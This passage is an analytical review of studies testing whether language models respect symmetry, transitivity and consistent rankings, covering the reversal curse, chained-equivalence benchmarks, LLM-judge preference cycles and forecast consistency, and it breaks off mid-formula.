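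A tester can put the links in the prompt or in the training data, and models handle the two very differently.

### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that learns "A is B" in training also learns "B is A". They used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, so that no model could have already learned the facts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came first for 30 celebrities, and the description always came first for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, all in the same order. The training data also gave facts about other celebrities in both orders, so the model could learn that such sentences can be reversed.

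| Order in training | Accuracy, question in the same order | Accuracy, question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These figures are for the largest GPT-3 model. A model might have learned something about a name it fails to produce, so Berglund and colleagues also compared probabilities. Given a description, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Smaller GPT-3 models and Llama-7b also scored close to zero on reversed questions, and training on a dataset more than ten times as large did not help.

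The evidence is weaker for real people. GPT-4 could name the parents of 1,000 celebrities 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When Berglund and colleagues named the parent and asked for the child, GPT-4 identified the child in only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. They suspect that the training text seldom names the parent first, but they call this tentative because they don't know what the text contained.

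The failure disappears when the prompt contains "A is B", and GPT-4 can then easily infer "B is A". The problem therefore seems to lie in how training stores facts, rather than in an inability to treat identity as symmetric. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, proposed a mechanism in the discussion of Berglund, Tong and colleagues' post *LLMs trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A"*. He compares the stored fact to an entry in a look-up table. Training creates an entry that maps "Tom Cruise" to his mother's name, but mapping her name to "Tom Cruise" would take a separate entry, which nothing in the training creates.

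Berglund and colleagues asked the model to recall a name, not to judge whether a name and a description belong to the same person, so their results are not a violation of symmetry in an agreement judgment. A yes-or-no question would contain both the name and the description, so a model could give the same answer in both orders and still be unable to recall either from the other.

### Does "A is B" state an identity?

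Berglund and colleagues describe the reversal curse as a failure of logical deduction, because "A = B" implies "B = A". But "is" does not always mean "equals". "The sky is blue" describes a property of the sky, and "students are humans" places one class inside another, so neither can be reversed. A model that reversed every sentence containing "is" would learn many false statements.

This is a good reason not to expect a general rule for reversing sentences, but it doesn't excuse the results. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) points out that each description in the dataset refers to only one individual. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" therefore states an identity, and anyone who knows what a composer is can reverse it.

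Berglund and colleagues also found the curse in sentences whose two parts are not linked by "is". They fine-tuned Llama models on instructions in two equivalent forms, "Answer [question] with [answer]" and "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". The models then answered the questions with accuracy above 80% after training on the first form and below 7% after training on the second, a gap that an ambiguity in the word "is" cannot explain.

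Later work shows that the curse depends on how a model learns from text. GPT-3 and Llama learn by predicting each word from the words before it. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, whose training includes filling gaps in a text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A fine-tuning method from the same paper raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping chosen strings such as names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more ordinary text won't solve the problem, because so many facts are rare.

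Nanda objects that training on reversed text sidesteps the interesting question, since the model still doesn't infer "B is A" from "A is B". Although this hardly matters if the goal is only to recall facts in both directions, it matters for a test of symmetry, because a model trained on both orders can produce either without inferring it from the other.

### Teaching a model new symbols

Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, avoided the word "is". They added new symbols to the vocabularies of two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They trained only the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the new symbols and left the rest of each network unchanged, so anything the model then inferred about equality had to come from abilities it already had.

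For equality, the training data consisted of two chains (v₁ = v₂, v₂ = v₃ and so on, and the same for u) and one statement that a v and a u are not equal. The model then answered yes-or-no questions about pairs it had not seen. A second version of the training data also included examples of the properties not under test. For comparison, Shaki and colleagues put the links in the prompt, with ordinary letters as symbols. They did not let the models write out any reasoning.

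| Property of equality | Llama: trained on links only | Llama: with extra examples | Llama: links in prompt | Mistral: trained on links only | Mistral: with extra examples | Mistral: links in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | 86% | 98% | 90% | 82% | 94% | 41% |
| Symmetry | 75% | 62% to 72% | 81% | 65% | 40% to 49% | 52% |
| Transitivity over 2 links | 62% | 57% | 60% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
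| Transitivity over 3 links | 60% | 55% | 51% | 63% | 51% | 51% |
| Transitivity over 4 links | 46% | 45% | 45% | 51% | 45% | 50% |

Models trained on the links alone scored 86% and 82% on **reflexivity**, but these scores are not evidence that they learned it. About 89% of the training statements were equalities, so a model that simply called statements true at that rate would score 89%. The scores of 98% and 94% with extra examples are much better evidence.

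On **symmetry**, Llama scored above chance (50%) in all three conditions, while Mistral did so only after training on links alone. These results are fragile. Shaki and colleagues repeated each experiment ten times and also tested the average of the ten vectors for each symbol. With the averaged vectors, accuracy after training on links alone was 47% for both models.

Transitivity was the weakest property. No score exceeded 65%, and over four links both models scored at or near chance. Putting the links in the prompt did not help.

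A high score on "less than" can be misleading. When the training data contained only true statements, Llama scored 97% to 99% on transitivity, where every test statement was true, but 1% on asymmetry, where every test statement was false. It had apparently learned to call everything true. With extra examples, its accuracy on transitivity rose from 61% for chains of two links to 90% for chains of nine. Shaki and colleagues suggest that the model learned something like a noisy position on a line for each symbol, which makes symbols that are far apart easier to compare. People likewise compare distant numbers faster than close ones. Equality doesn't order symbols along a line, and Llama's accuracy on it fell as the chains got longer. For "is a proper subset of", Llama with extra examples scored 63% to 68% on transitivity, with no clear trend.

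Shaki and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity of "is" causes the reversal curse, since small models can learn symmetry without that word. But they also replaced recall with a yes-or-no question that contains both symbols, so a network can compare the symbols' vectors and needs no entry that leads from one to the other. Their experiment therefore doesn't show which of the two changes let the models learn symmetry. Llama's failure on reversed instructions also counts against their explanation.

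### Chains of links in a prompt

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks*, tested transitivity with much larger sets of equivalences. In their Equivalence Class Problem, the prompt lists equivalences between variables and the model has to answer whether two of the variables are equivalent. If the variables are points and the equivalences are lines between them, the answer is "yes" exactly when a path connects the two points. All the points that can be reached from one another form a connected component, and each component is one group of equivalent variables.

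Take five variables, a₁ to a₅, and three links: a₁ = a₄, a₄ = a₂ and a₂ = a₅. To find everything equivalent to a₁, start with a₁ and keep adding whatever has a link to a variable already in the group. This adds a₄, then a₂, then a₅. No link mentions a₃, so it stays alone. Of the ten possible pairs, six are equivalent:

- Three pairs have a direct link.
- Two pairs, a₁ with a₂ and a₄ with a₅, need a chain of two links.
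- One pair, a₁ with a₅, needs a chain of three.

The answer is "no" for the four pairs that include a₃. It means only that the equivalence does not follow from the links, since the list contains no statement that a₃ differs from the others.

A model that ignores transitivity and answers "yes" only to direct links would still get seven of the ten pairs right. The results by chain length matter because overall accuracy can hide a complete failure to chain links.

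Zheng and colleagues generated the links at random, with the same probability for every pair, and varied that probability from 0 to 1. The table gives each model's highest error rate with 144 variables across all the probabilities. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

| Model | Type | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and V3.2 | non-reasoning | over 90% |
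| Gemini 3 Flash | non-reasoning | about 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | reasoning | about 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-thinking | reasoning | about 1.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | reasoning | about 1.0% |

The two versions of V3.2 give the clearest comparison because they are the same model with its reasoning switched off or on, so size and training data can't explain the difference in their results. Gemini's result also shows that a model without written reasoning doesn't have to fail as badly as DeepSeek's did.

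Without reasoning, V3.2 was wrong on about 4.4% of pairs with a direct link, 58% of those two links apart and 85% of those three links apart. Guessing would give an error rate of 50%, so the last figure is not near random, although Zheng and colleagues describe it that way. It means that the model usually answered "no" when it should have answered "yes".

This also explains why its errors peaked near a link probability of ln n/(n − 1), where n is the number of variables. For 144 variables, this is about 3.5%. At that point, almost all the variables belong to one group, but only about 3.5% of pairs have a direct link. A model that accepted only direct links would be wrong on about 95% of pairs, close to the error rate Zheng and colleagues measured. Answering "no" whenever there is no direct link is enough to produce the peak, although they attribute it to the chaotic structure of the problem.

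Suppose variables A, B and C have links from A to B and from B to C but not from A to C. If V3.2 answered each question independently, its conditional violation rate would be about 58%. The rate would be 4.4% if the model were also as accurate on A and C as on direct links. The model has particular trouble with the chaining step, and errors on individual pairs do not account for the violations here, unlike in many of the earlier tests.

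R1-0528 was wrong on about 0.04% of pairs three links apart and 0.78% of pairs seven links apart. If every step had the same small chance of going wrong, the error rate at seven links would be only about 0.09%. Perhaps errors rise faster than that because long chains occur mostly in problems with many dead ends, which make each step harder to find. R1's errors peaked nearer a link probability of 1/n, where the chains are longest. With 200 variables, its error rate exceeded 10% at some link probabilities, even when each prompt asked only one question.

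Zheng and colleagues also tried to improve V3.2 through the prompt, again with 144 variables:

- Stating the rules of equivalence made no noticeable difference, and worked examples helped little at most.
- Describing the task as finding connected components in a graph consistently reduced errors.
- Sampling five answers and accepting any correct one helped, but the error rate stayed high at the hardest probabilities.

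The last result is striking for a yes-or-no question, since five coin flips would include the right answer 97% of the time. V3.2 must have repeatedly given the same wrong answer. It had apparently learned the rule but could not carry out the search in a single step. The study tested only models from 2025, so its conclusion that the problem remains open may not hold for newer ones.

### Three propositions and two links

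Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested the smallest possible case. In one of their 14 tasks, the prompt labels propositions only with Roman numerals and gives the relations between I and II and between II and III. The model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Unknown" to whether III is equivalent to I.

| I and II | II and III | Is III equivalent to I? |
|---|---|---|
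| equivalent | equivalent | yes |
| equivalent | incompatible | no |
| incompatible | equivalent | no |
| incompatible | incompatible | unknown |

The last row is open because two statements that are both incompatible with a third may or may not agree with each other. "John is in Rome" and "John is in Paris" are both incompatible with "John is in Berlin", and they disagree, but two sentences that both put John in Rome are also incompatible with it, and they agree. If "incompatible" meant "has the opposite truth value", the answer would be "yes", by the two-value rule. Qin and colleagues' gene-network task works this way, since a gene that represses a repressor has the effect of an activator.

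They tested 11 open-weight models with between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters, and switched off the reasoning mode of those that had one. For each task they plot accuracy against model size, without giving percentages in the text. Overall, they found that models with more than about ten billion parameters could infer unstated relationships, and that in most tasks the larger models did so reliably. The models did as well with random three-letter strings as with familiar names. They were worse at recognising when no conclusion follows. In the comparison tasks, the models did not reliably answer "Unknown" when the two statements left the order open, as when Alice and Carol are both taller than Beth.

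These models chained two links without writing anything down, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 usually failed to. The likely reason is that Qin and colleagues' prompts contain only two links, while Zheng and colleagues' prompts contain about 360 at the probability where V3.2 did worst. A model may be able to combine two links but unable to find the right two among hundreds.

Qin and colleagues also examined how the models store the links. For the propositions, they recorded a model's internal state as it read "I is equivalent to II. II is equivalent to III", and again with "incompatible with" in the first sentence. They then copied the part of the state for the second sentence from the second recording into the first. If the model had already inferred how III relates to I while reading, this would have changed its answer to "incompatible". Across the tasks, the models' answers generally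 still matched the original first sentence. The models seem to store each link separately and combine the links only when a question requires it, though Qin and colleagues found exceptions, mostly in a task about family trees.

A model that works this way has no stored list of groups to keep its answers consistent. Qin and colleagues showed this by editing the stored links in the family-tree task. After one edit, the model still named Beth as Alice's daughter but named Daisy as Beth's mother, and no family tree fits both answers. When they made a corresponding edit with yes-or-no questions, the answers in both directions changed together. This supports the distinction drawn above for the reversal curse between recalling a name and judging a pair, which are different tasks even when they concern the same fact.

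### Given links and the model's own judgments

A model that reasons perfectly from given equivalences can still break transitivity in its own judgments. Suppose a tester has three statements of a boiling point, in Celsius, Fahrenheit and kelvin, and asks about each pair in a separate conversation. When the model compares the Celsius and kelvin statements, its earlier answers about Fahrenheit are not in the prompt, so it can't reason from them. It has to judge the two statements directly, and being able to infer "A = C" from "A = B" and "B = C" does not correct a mistake about temperature scales.

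A model that fails to chain equivalences doesn't necessarily make incoherent judgments either. As shown earlier, its answers about whether two statements have the same truth value are transitive if it has a fixed verdict on each statement and compares the verdicts, which requires no chaining. V3.2's trouble with 144 abstract variables is therefore not evidence about its judgments of statements about the world.

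A tester who asks all the questions in one conversation measures both abilities at once, because the model's earlier answers then serve as given links. Violations may become rarer, but one mistake can lead to others. In the five-variable example, suppose the variables are statements and a₃ differs from the other four, but the model wrongly judges that a₃ agrees with a₅. If the model reasons from that answer, it will conclude that a₃ also agrees with a₁, a₂ and a₄. Its ten answers are then consistent, but four are wrong instead of one. Asking each question in a separate conversation prevents this and shows whether the model's judgments are consistent without help from its earlier answers.

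## From 2024: preferences, ties and rankings

Developers often use language models to judge which of two texts is better, because paying people to compare thousands of texts is slow and expensive. These comparisons can contradict each other just as agreement judgments can, but "better than" is an order, not an equivalence relation. Nothing is better than itself, so reflexivity doesn't apply. If A is better than B, then B is not better than A, which is the opposite of symmetry. Transitivity is the only one of the three properties that applies to both kinds of judgment. A model violates it by judging A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, and no ranking can fit all three judgments.

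"Equally good", by contrast, must be reflexive, symmetric and transitive in a consistent ranking with ties. Each item has exactly one level, and two items are equally good if they have the same level.

A single error usually breaks transitivity in fewer triples in a ranking than among equivalent statements. One wrong "no" among ten equivalent statements breaks eight triples. If a model reverses two neighbours in a ranking of ten items, it breaks none, because its answers still fit a ranking. Reversing the best and the worst item breaks eight. If each answer is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, three ranked items form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). At e = 5% this is 4.75%, compared with a 13.5% chance that the answers about three equivalent statements break transitivity.

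### Three measures of consistent preference

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, defined three scores, for each of which 100% is perfect:

- Transitivity is the share of randomly drawn sets of K items whose comparisons contain no cycle. They report it for sets of five.
- Order-independence, which they call commutativity, is the share of pairs for which the same item wins whichever comes first in the prompt.
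- Negation invariance is the share of comparisons in which the model picks one item as better and the other as worse.

They left out reflexivity because people seldom ask a model to compare an item with itself.

Random answers give a baseline for transitivity. Five items make ten pairs, and each pair has two possible winners, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible outcomes. Only 5! = 120 of these, about 12%, are free of cycles, one for each possible ranking. For K items, there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) outcomes. (Liu and colleagues print 2^K, which would give 32 outcomes for five items, fewer than the 120 rankings.) The share without cycles falls from 75% for three items to 0.24% for seven, so scores for different set sizes are not comparable.

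They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 on three tasks. In the first, the model chose the more coherent of two summaries of a text. In the second, it chose which of two passages was more relevant to a question, and in the third, it judged which of two events in a short story happened later. The table gives results on the summary task for six models, which either answered directly or wrote out their reasoning first.

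| Model | Transitivity, direct | Transitivity, with reasoning | Order-independence, direct | Order-independence, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95.1% | 64.7% | 59.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0% | 65.0% | 76.1% | 64.8% |
| Phi-3-medium | 96.2% | 82.3% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.8% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 71.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 82.5% | 63.3% | 67.5% | 64.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 93.1% | 79.4% | 72.8% | 76.1% |

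All the transitivity scores are far above 12%, but some of this consistency may come from position bias, a tendency to favour whichever item comes first or second. The published algorithm compares each pair once and shows the item that is earlier in the list first. A model that always chose the first item would therefore rank the items in list order and score 100% without comparing them. It would also fail the test of order-independence on every pair, so the two scores need to be read together. Mistral-7B, for example, has the second-highest transitivity in the table, but swapping the two summaries changed its choice for 40% of pairs. The order-independence test differs in this way from the symmetry test for agreement, which a model can pass by always answering "yes".

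Writing out the reasoning lowered transitivity in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and task, and left it unchanged in the other. Its effect on order-independence was mixed, with a rise in 17 of the 30. Liu and colleagues suggest that models apply different standards to different comparisons when they write out their reasoning. Reasoning may also weaken position bias and so remove the transitivity that the bias produced, which would fit Mistral-7B's results on the summaries. Random variation is a third possible explanation. When Liu and colleagues sampled ten reasoned answers to each question, models whose answers varied more also tended to be less transitive.

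This is consistent with the large benefit of written reasoning in the tests with given equivalences, because here the model has no given equivalences to combine.

Cycles matter when a program sorts items by asking a model to compare them, because such programs assume transitivity so that they can make fewer comparisons. Liu and colleagues point out that Phi-3-mini ranked summaries better than GPT-3.5 did, although it agreed with people slightly less often on individual pairs, and they attribute this to its higher transitivity. But the two rankings correlated almost equally with human judgments, at 0.339 and 0.335. Mistral-7B had the second-highest transitivity of the five models tested and the lowest correlation, 0.277.

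### Training on repaired comparisons

Human comparisons also contain cycles, and a model trained on them may learn to be inconsistent. REPAIR, a training method from the same paper, turns the human comparisons into a ranking and then trains the model on comparisons taken from that ranking. Items are ranked by their wins minus their losses, divided by the number of comparisons they took part in.

Suppose people preferred A to B, B to C, C to A, and A to D. A has two wins and one loss, for a score of 1/3. B and C each have one win and one loss and score 0, while D scores −1. The ranking is A, then B and C together, then D. REPAIR therefore reverses the judgment that C beats A, drops the comparison of B with C, and adds two comparisons, B over D and C over D. The resulting five comparisons contain no cycle, unlike the original four.

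Liu and colleagues tested this on people's comparisons of summaries. The comparisons contained almost no cycles, so the researchers reversed 10% of the labels at random to imitate noisier data. They then trained Llama-3-8B on either the noisy or the repaired comparisons.

| Training | Agreement with people | Transitivity | Order-independence | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 81.1% | 70.2% | 63.8% |
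| Noisy comparisons | 70.3% | 91.9% | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Repaired comparisons | 70.1% | 95.4% | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| Repaired, plus "which is worse?" | 69.7% | 95.2% | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the gain in transitivity and order-independence came from ordinary training, before any repair. REPAIR added 3.5 points of transitivity, compared with 5.1 in a second experiment on summaries and 4.6 in one on passages. Its effect on order-independence is less certain. The table shows a gain of 2.8 points, but the model trained on noisy comparisons scored 88.4% here and 79.6% in the second experiment, a much larger difference under the same settings. Negation invariance improved only when the training data included questions about which summary was worse.

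The repaired dataset was also about twice as large as the noisy one. When the two were equal in size, REPAIR still raised transitivity from 92.4% to 96.3%, but agreement with people fell from 71.3% to 69.1%. REPAIR always constructs a consistent ranking, but that ranking can be wrong.

### When two answers tie

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tested transitivity when a judge can also call two answers equal. They counted two kinds of violation. In one, A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. In the other, A ties with B and B ties with C, but A and C do not tie.

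Ties create many more ways to be inconsistent. If each of three comparisons can end in a win, a loss or a tie, there are 27 possible outcomes, of which 13 fit a ranking with ties. Of the other 14, two are cycles without ties and 12 contain at least one tie. Wang and colleagues found that most violations came from ties.

Many of these ties came from the order in which the answers were shown. In the standard procedure they tested, the judge compares each pair in both orders, and the program records a tie if the two results differ. Such ties can break transitivity even if the judge ranks the answers consistently. Suppose a judge scores three answers at 5.0, 4.6 and 4.2 and adds 0.5 to whichever comes first. The first two answers each win when shown first, so the program records a tie, and the same happens with the second and third. But the 5.0 answer beats the 4.2 answer in both orders. Ties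 that only mean two answers are close in quality need not be transitive, so these violations reveal position bias rather than a contradictory view of which answers are equally good.

TrustJudge replaces the rule with one that uses the judge's probabilities. Suppose the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better, B 20% and a tie 10% when A comes first, and 40%, 50% and 10% when B comes first. The standard procedure records a tie because each answer wins once. TrustJudge adds the probabilities from the two orders, so A wins with a total of 110, against 70 for B and 20 for a tie. The table gives the share of sets of four or five answers with at least one violation.

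| Judge | Four answers, standard | Four answers, TrustJudge | Five answers, standard | Five answers, TrustJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.4% | 8.1% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.3% | 3.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.2% | 1.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 2.8% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

The improvement is large and needs no training. TrustJudge also matched the human-checked verdicts 1.2 to 6.9 points more often, but part of this gain may come simply from breaking ties. When the human-checked verdict names a winner, a tie always counts as wrong, so even guessing the winner would score better.

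A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did much worse than the original, with violations in 44.6% of sets of four under the standard procedure. Wang and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics made it lose its ability to judge. They tested only one small model of this kind, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning models in general.

### Few cycles, many affected documents

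*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles, which produced the averages of 0.8% to 4.1% mentioned earlier. Eight summaries make 56 triples, and deciding each comparison by coin flip would turn 25% of them into cycles on average. The paper argues that such low averages hide how many articles have at least one cycle.

They hide more for some judges than for others. The table gives the results for coherence, and its last column shows the share of articles that would have at least one cycle if cycles occurred independently across triples at the average rate.

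| Judge | Average share of triples in a cycle | Articles with a cycle | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 36% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 71% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 90% |

Llama's two figures are what you would expect if cycles were rare and scattered, since each article has 56 triples. Mistral's cycles are concentrated in fewer articles. In its worst case, 30.4% of the triples were cycles, more than coin flips would produce on average. One reversed answer can create up to six cycles among eight summaries, which explains some of the clustering. Another explanation in the paper is that some articles have summaries that differ only subtly in quality. Removing all cycles by reversing as few answers as possible did not consistently bring the rankings closer to people's.

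Studies can also use different denominators for their violation rates. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, a dataset of 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to questions, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They treat a triple as untestable if one answer wins both of the first two comparisons, because no third result could then complete a cycle. The term suggests that they leave these triples out of the denominator. If so, their rates would look higher than those for the summaries even if cycles were equally common.

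Suppose five of 300 triples are cycles. All five are testable, but only about a third of the other 295 are, because a triple without a cycle is testable only if its first two comparisons share the middle-ranked answer. That leaves about 103 testable triples and a violation rate of 4.9%, although fewer than 2% of all triples are cycles. By the same calculation, Gemini's violation rate of 15.3% means that roughly 6% of all its triples are cycles.

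GPT-4o disagreed with people's preferences on 31% of the pairs in a test sample. If these disagreements were independent errors about one true ranking, about 21% of triples would be cycles. The observed rate is much lower, which suggests that most of the disagreements reflect a stable difference in taste, or noise in the human votes, rather than random errors by the model.

A judge without cycles can still be unreliable. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, give the example of a judge that picks a new ranking at random on every run. Each run is transitive, but the rankings differ from run to run. They asked three small models to decide which of two homeless households or emergency patients should have priority. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Qwen's rankings were the most stable between runs on all four, but it had the most cycles on three.

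They also randomised which case came first in each comparison. This removes the false transitivity described above, because a model that always picks the first case then appears to choose at random.

### Random variation or real intransitivity?

A cycle does not show whether a model lacks a ranking or has one and applies it unreliably. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, addressed this with stochastic choice models, which describe how an agent with consistent preferences could still vary in its choices. They tested three:

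- In the weak utility model, the agent has one ranking and chooses the higher-ranked option at least half the time for every pair.
- The high certainty model raises this threshold to 90%.
- In the general random utility model, the agent switches between several rankings, each of which is transitive.

A model that switches between rankings can produce what looks like a cycle. Suppose a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each 60% of the time. No single ranking fits these majorities, but a model would produce them if it used the ranking xyz 40% of the time and each of yzx, zxy and zyx 20% of the time.

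Conversely, a model that always prefers x to y and y to z, but prefers x to z only half the time, satisfies the weak utility model but can't be switching between transitive rankings. Every ranking it used would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z.

Wasson and colleagues used short descriptions of wrongdoing, each of which violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. Five language models chose the worse of two violations. The seven principles make 21 pairs, and the researchers tested each pair in both orders with six groups of descriptions, ranging from most to least severe. This gave 60 sets of choices. The researchers read the probability of each answer from the model instead of sampling answers, so sampling error could not make the choices inconsistent.

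| Model | Weak utility (of 12 sets) | High certainty (of 12 sets) | Random utility (of 12 sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| All five models (of 60 sets) | 36 | 8 | 13 |

If the favoured option in each pair were random, only 0.24% of sets would satisfy the weak utility model, but 60% did. At most 49 sets satisfied either the weak or the random utility model, so at least 11 fit neither a single ranking with errors nor a mixture of rankings.

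Some of the other failures may be slight. The weak utility test counts a preference of 49% as a full violation where a ranking requires 50%. A language model that prefers x to y and y to z with certainty fails the random utility model if it prefers x to z with only 95% certainty. GPT-5.2 satisfied the high certainty model on six sets but the random utility model on only five, so at least one of its failures involved a clear ranking and no cycle.

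Order effects were more serious. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group, reversing the order within the pairs changed the ranking or the pattern of violations. In one group, Grok 4.1 Fast's ranking nearly reversed, and physical harm moved from the worst violation to second from last. A strong position bias would have this effect if the pairs followed a fixed list, since each order could then give a transitive ranking that mostly reflected the list.

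When Wasson and colleagues averaged each language model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five language models satisfied both the weak and the random utility models. All four ranked physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad. The researchers call this shared ranking an artefact of averaging. Gemini 2.5 Flash had not satisfied the random utility model on any individual set. Probabilities that satisfy the random utility model on every set still satisfy it when averaged, because averaging mixtures of rankings gives another mixture of rankings. But averaging can also make inconsistent choices appear to satisfy it.

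But averaging the two orders can also cancel position bias and reveal a ranking that the bias had hidden. Wasson and colleagues' average combines different orders with different descriptions, so it can't distinguish such a ranking from an artefact. Averaging only the two orders within each severity group would. They also ran all five models with reasoning switched off, and they leave open whether deliberation would make the choices more transitive.

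## 2025 and 2026: the truth judgments of recent models

No published study appears to have tested all three axioms on the agreement judgments of the strongest models of 2026. The 2023 results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 don't show how these models would perform, because newer models differ in size, training and the use of written reasoning. Recent studies, mostly of models from 2024 and 2025, have tested related abilities, such as judging paraphrases in both orders, giving verdicts on single statements, and putting events in order.

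Two studies resemble the missing test. *Examining Reject Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Simulations* (2025) scores reflexivity, symmetry and transitivity separately, but its subjects are simulated learners, including BERT- and GPT-type networks, trained to match symbols. They reproduced nearly all the matches they had learned, but in many simulations they got only about a third of the new matches right, as they would by guessing among three options. Qin and colleagues tested much larger models but supplied the equivalences in the prompt instead of asking the models to judge them.

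### Paraphrase judgments in both orders

*The Order Effect* (Guan, Roosta and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor to the 2023 symmetry tests. It tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 1,725 sentence pairs from MRPC, asking "Are they semantically equivalent?", and repeated the test with the sentences in each pair swapped. In the table, recall is the share of equivalent pairs that the model judged equivalent.

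| Model and prompt | Recall, original order | Recall, swapped | F-score, original order | F-score, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o with two examples | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o mini with two examples | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Guan and colleagues conclude that the models remain sensitive to order. But they report only the scores for each order, not how many answers changed, and the scores barely constrain how often the models violate symmetry. Without examples, GPT-4o mini had equal F-scores in the two orders and missed 39% of the equivalent pairs in one and 40% in the other. If it missed nearly the same pairs both times, it changed its answer on about 1% of them. If it missed entirely different pairs, it changed its answer on 79%. Independent errors would give 48%.

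GPT-4o's F-score fell by two points, a drop small enough that chance could explain it, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o judges paraphrases more symmetrically than ChatGPT did. Guan and colleagues found larger drops when the models had to choose the better of two long answers to a question, a task that measures preference rather than judgments of agreement. GPT-4o mini's F-score on that task fell from 0.56 to 0.51.

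### Verdicts on single statements

A tester can also ask whether each statement is true and compare the verdicts. Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) did this with yes-or-no questions about facts in *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*. If a model answers "yes" to a statement, it should answer "no" to its negation. It should answer "yes" to "A and B" exactly when it accepts both parts, and "yes" to "A or B" when it accepts at least one. Reordering the parts should not change its answer. Ghosh and colleagues describe language models as infamous for answering inconsistently when a question changes in form but not in meaning.

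*LogiConBench*, a benchmark submitted to ICLR 2026, reports that GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast exceed 95% accuracy on several older consistency datasets, including the one from Ghosh and colleagues. If that figure refers to individual verdicts, these models break the negation rule on fewer than 10% of pairs, because each violation, as with symmetry, requires at least one wrong verdict.

### How the rule for verdicts becomes a rule for probabilities

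Yes-or-no verdicts don't show how confident a model is. A forecaster gives a probability instead, so the rule for equivalent statements needs a new version. For example, suppose A is "At noon tomorrow, the temperature in Oslo will be above 0 degrees Celsius" and B is the same statement with "32 degrees Fahrenheit". Nobody knows yet whether A and B are true, but they must both be true or both be false.

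For verdicts, the rule is v(A) = v(B), where v is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". For probabilities, split the cases in which A is true:

P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

The last term is zero, because B is true whenever A is. Swapping A and B in this argument gives P(B) = P(A and B), so P(A) = P(B). The rule for verdicts is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

The two versions can differ in which answers they count as bad. Suppose a model accepts any statement to which it assigns a probability above 0.5. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 then give the same verdict but clearly break the new rule, whereas 0.49 and 0.51 almost satisfy it despite giving opposite verdicts.

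Forecasts are seldom exactly equal, so a tester has to decide how large a difference matters. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to the Celsius statement and 0.6 to the Fahrenheit one. They treat these as prices in a market where moving the price of a statement from p to r earns ln(r/p) if it is true and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it is false. The best strategy moves both prices to the same r, chosen so that the total profit is the same either way:

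r²/(0.5 × 0.6) = (1 − r)²/(0.5 × 0.4).

This gives r = 0.55 and a guaranteed profit of about 0.01. For any two forecasts p and q of equivalent statements, the profit is

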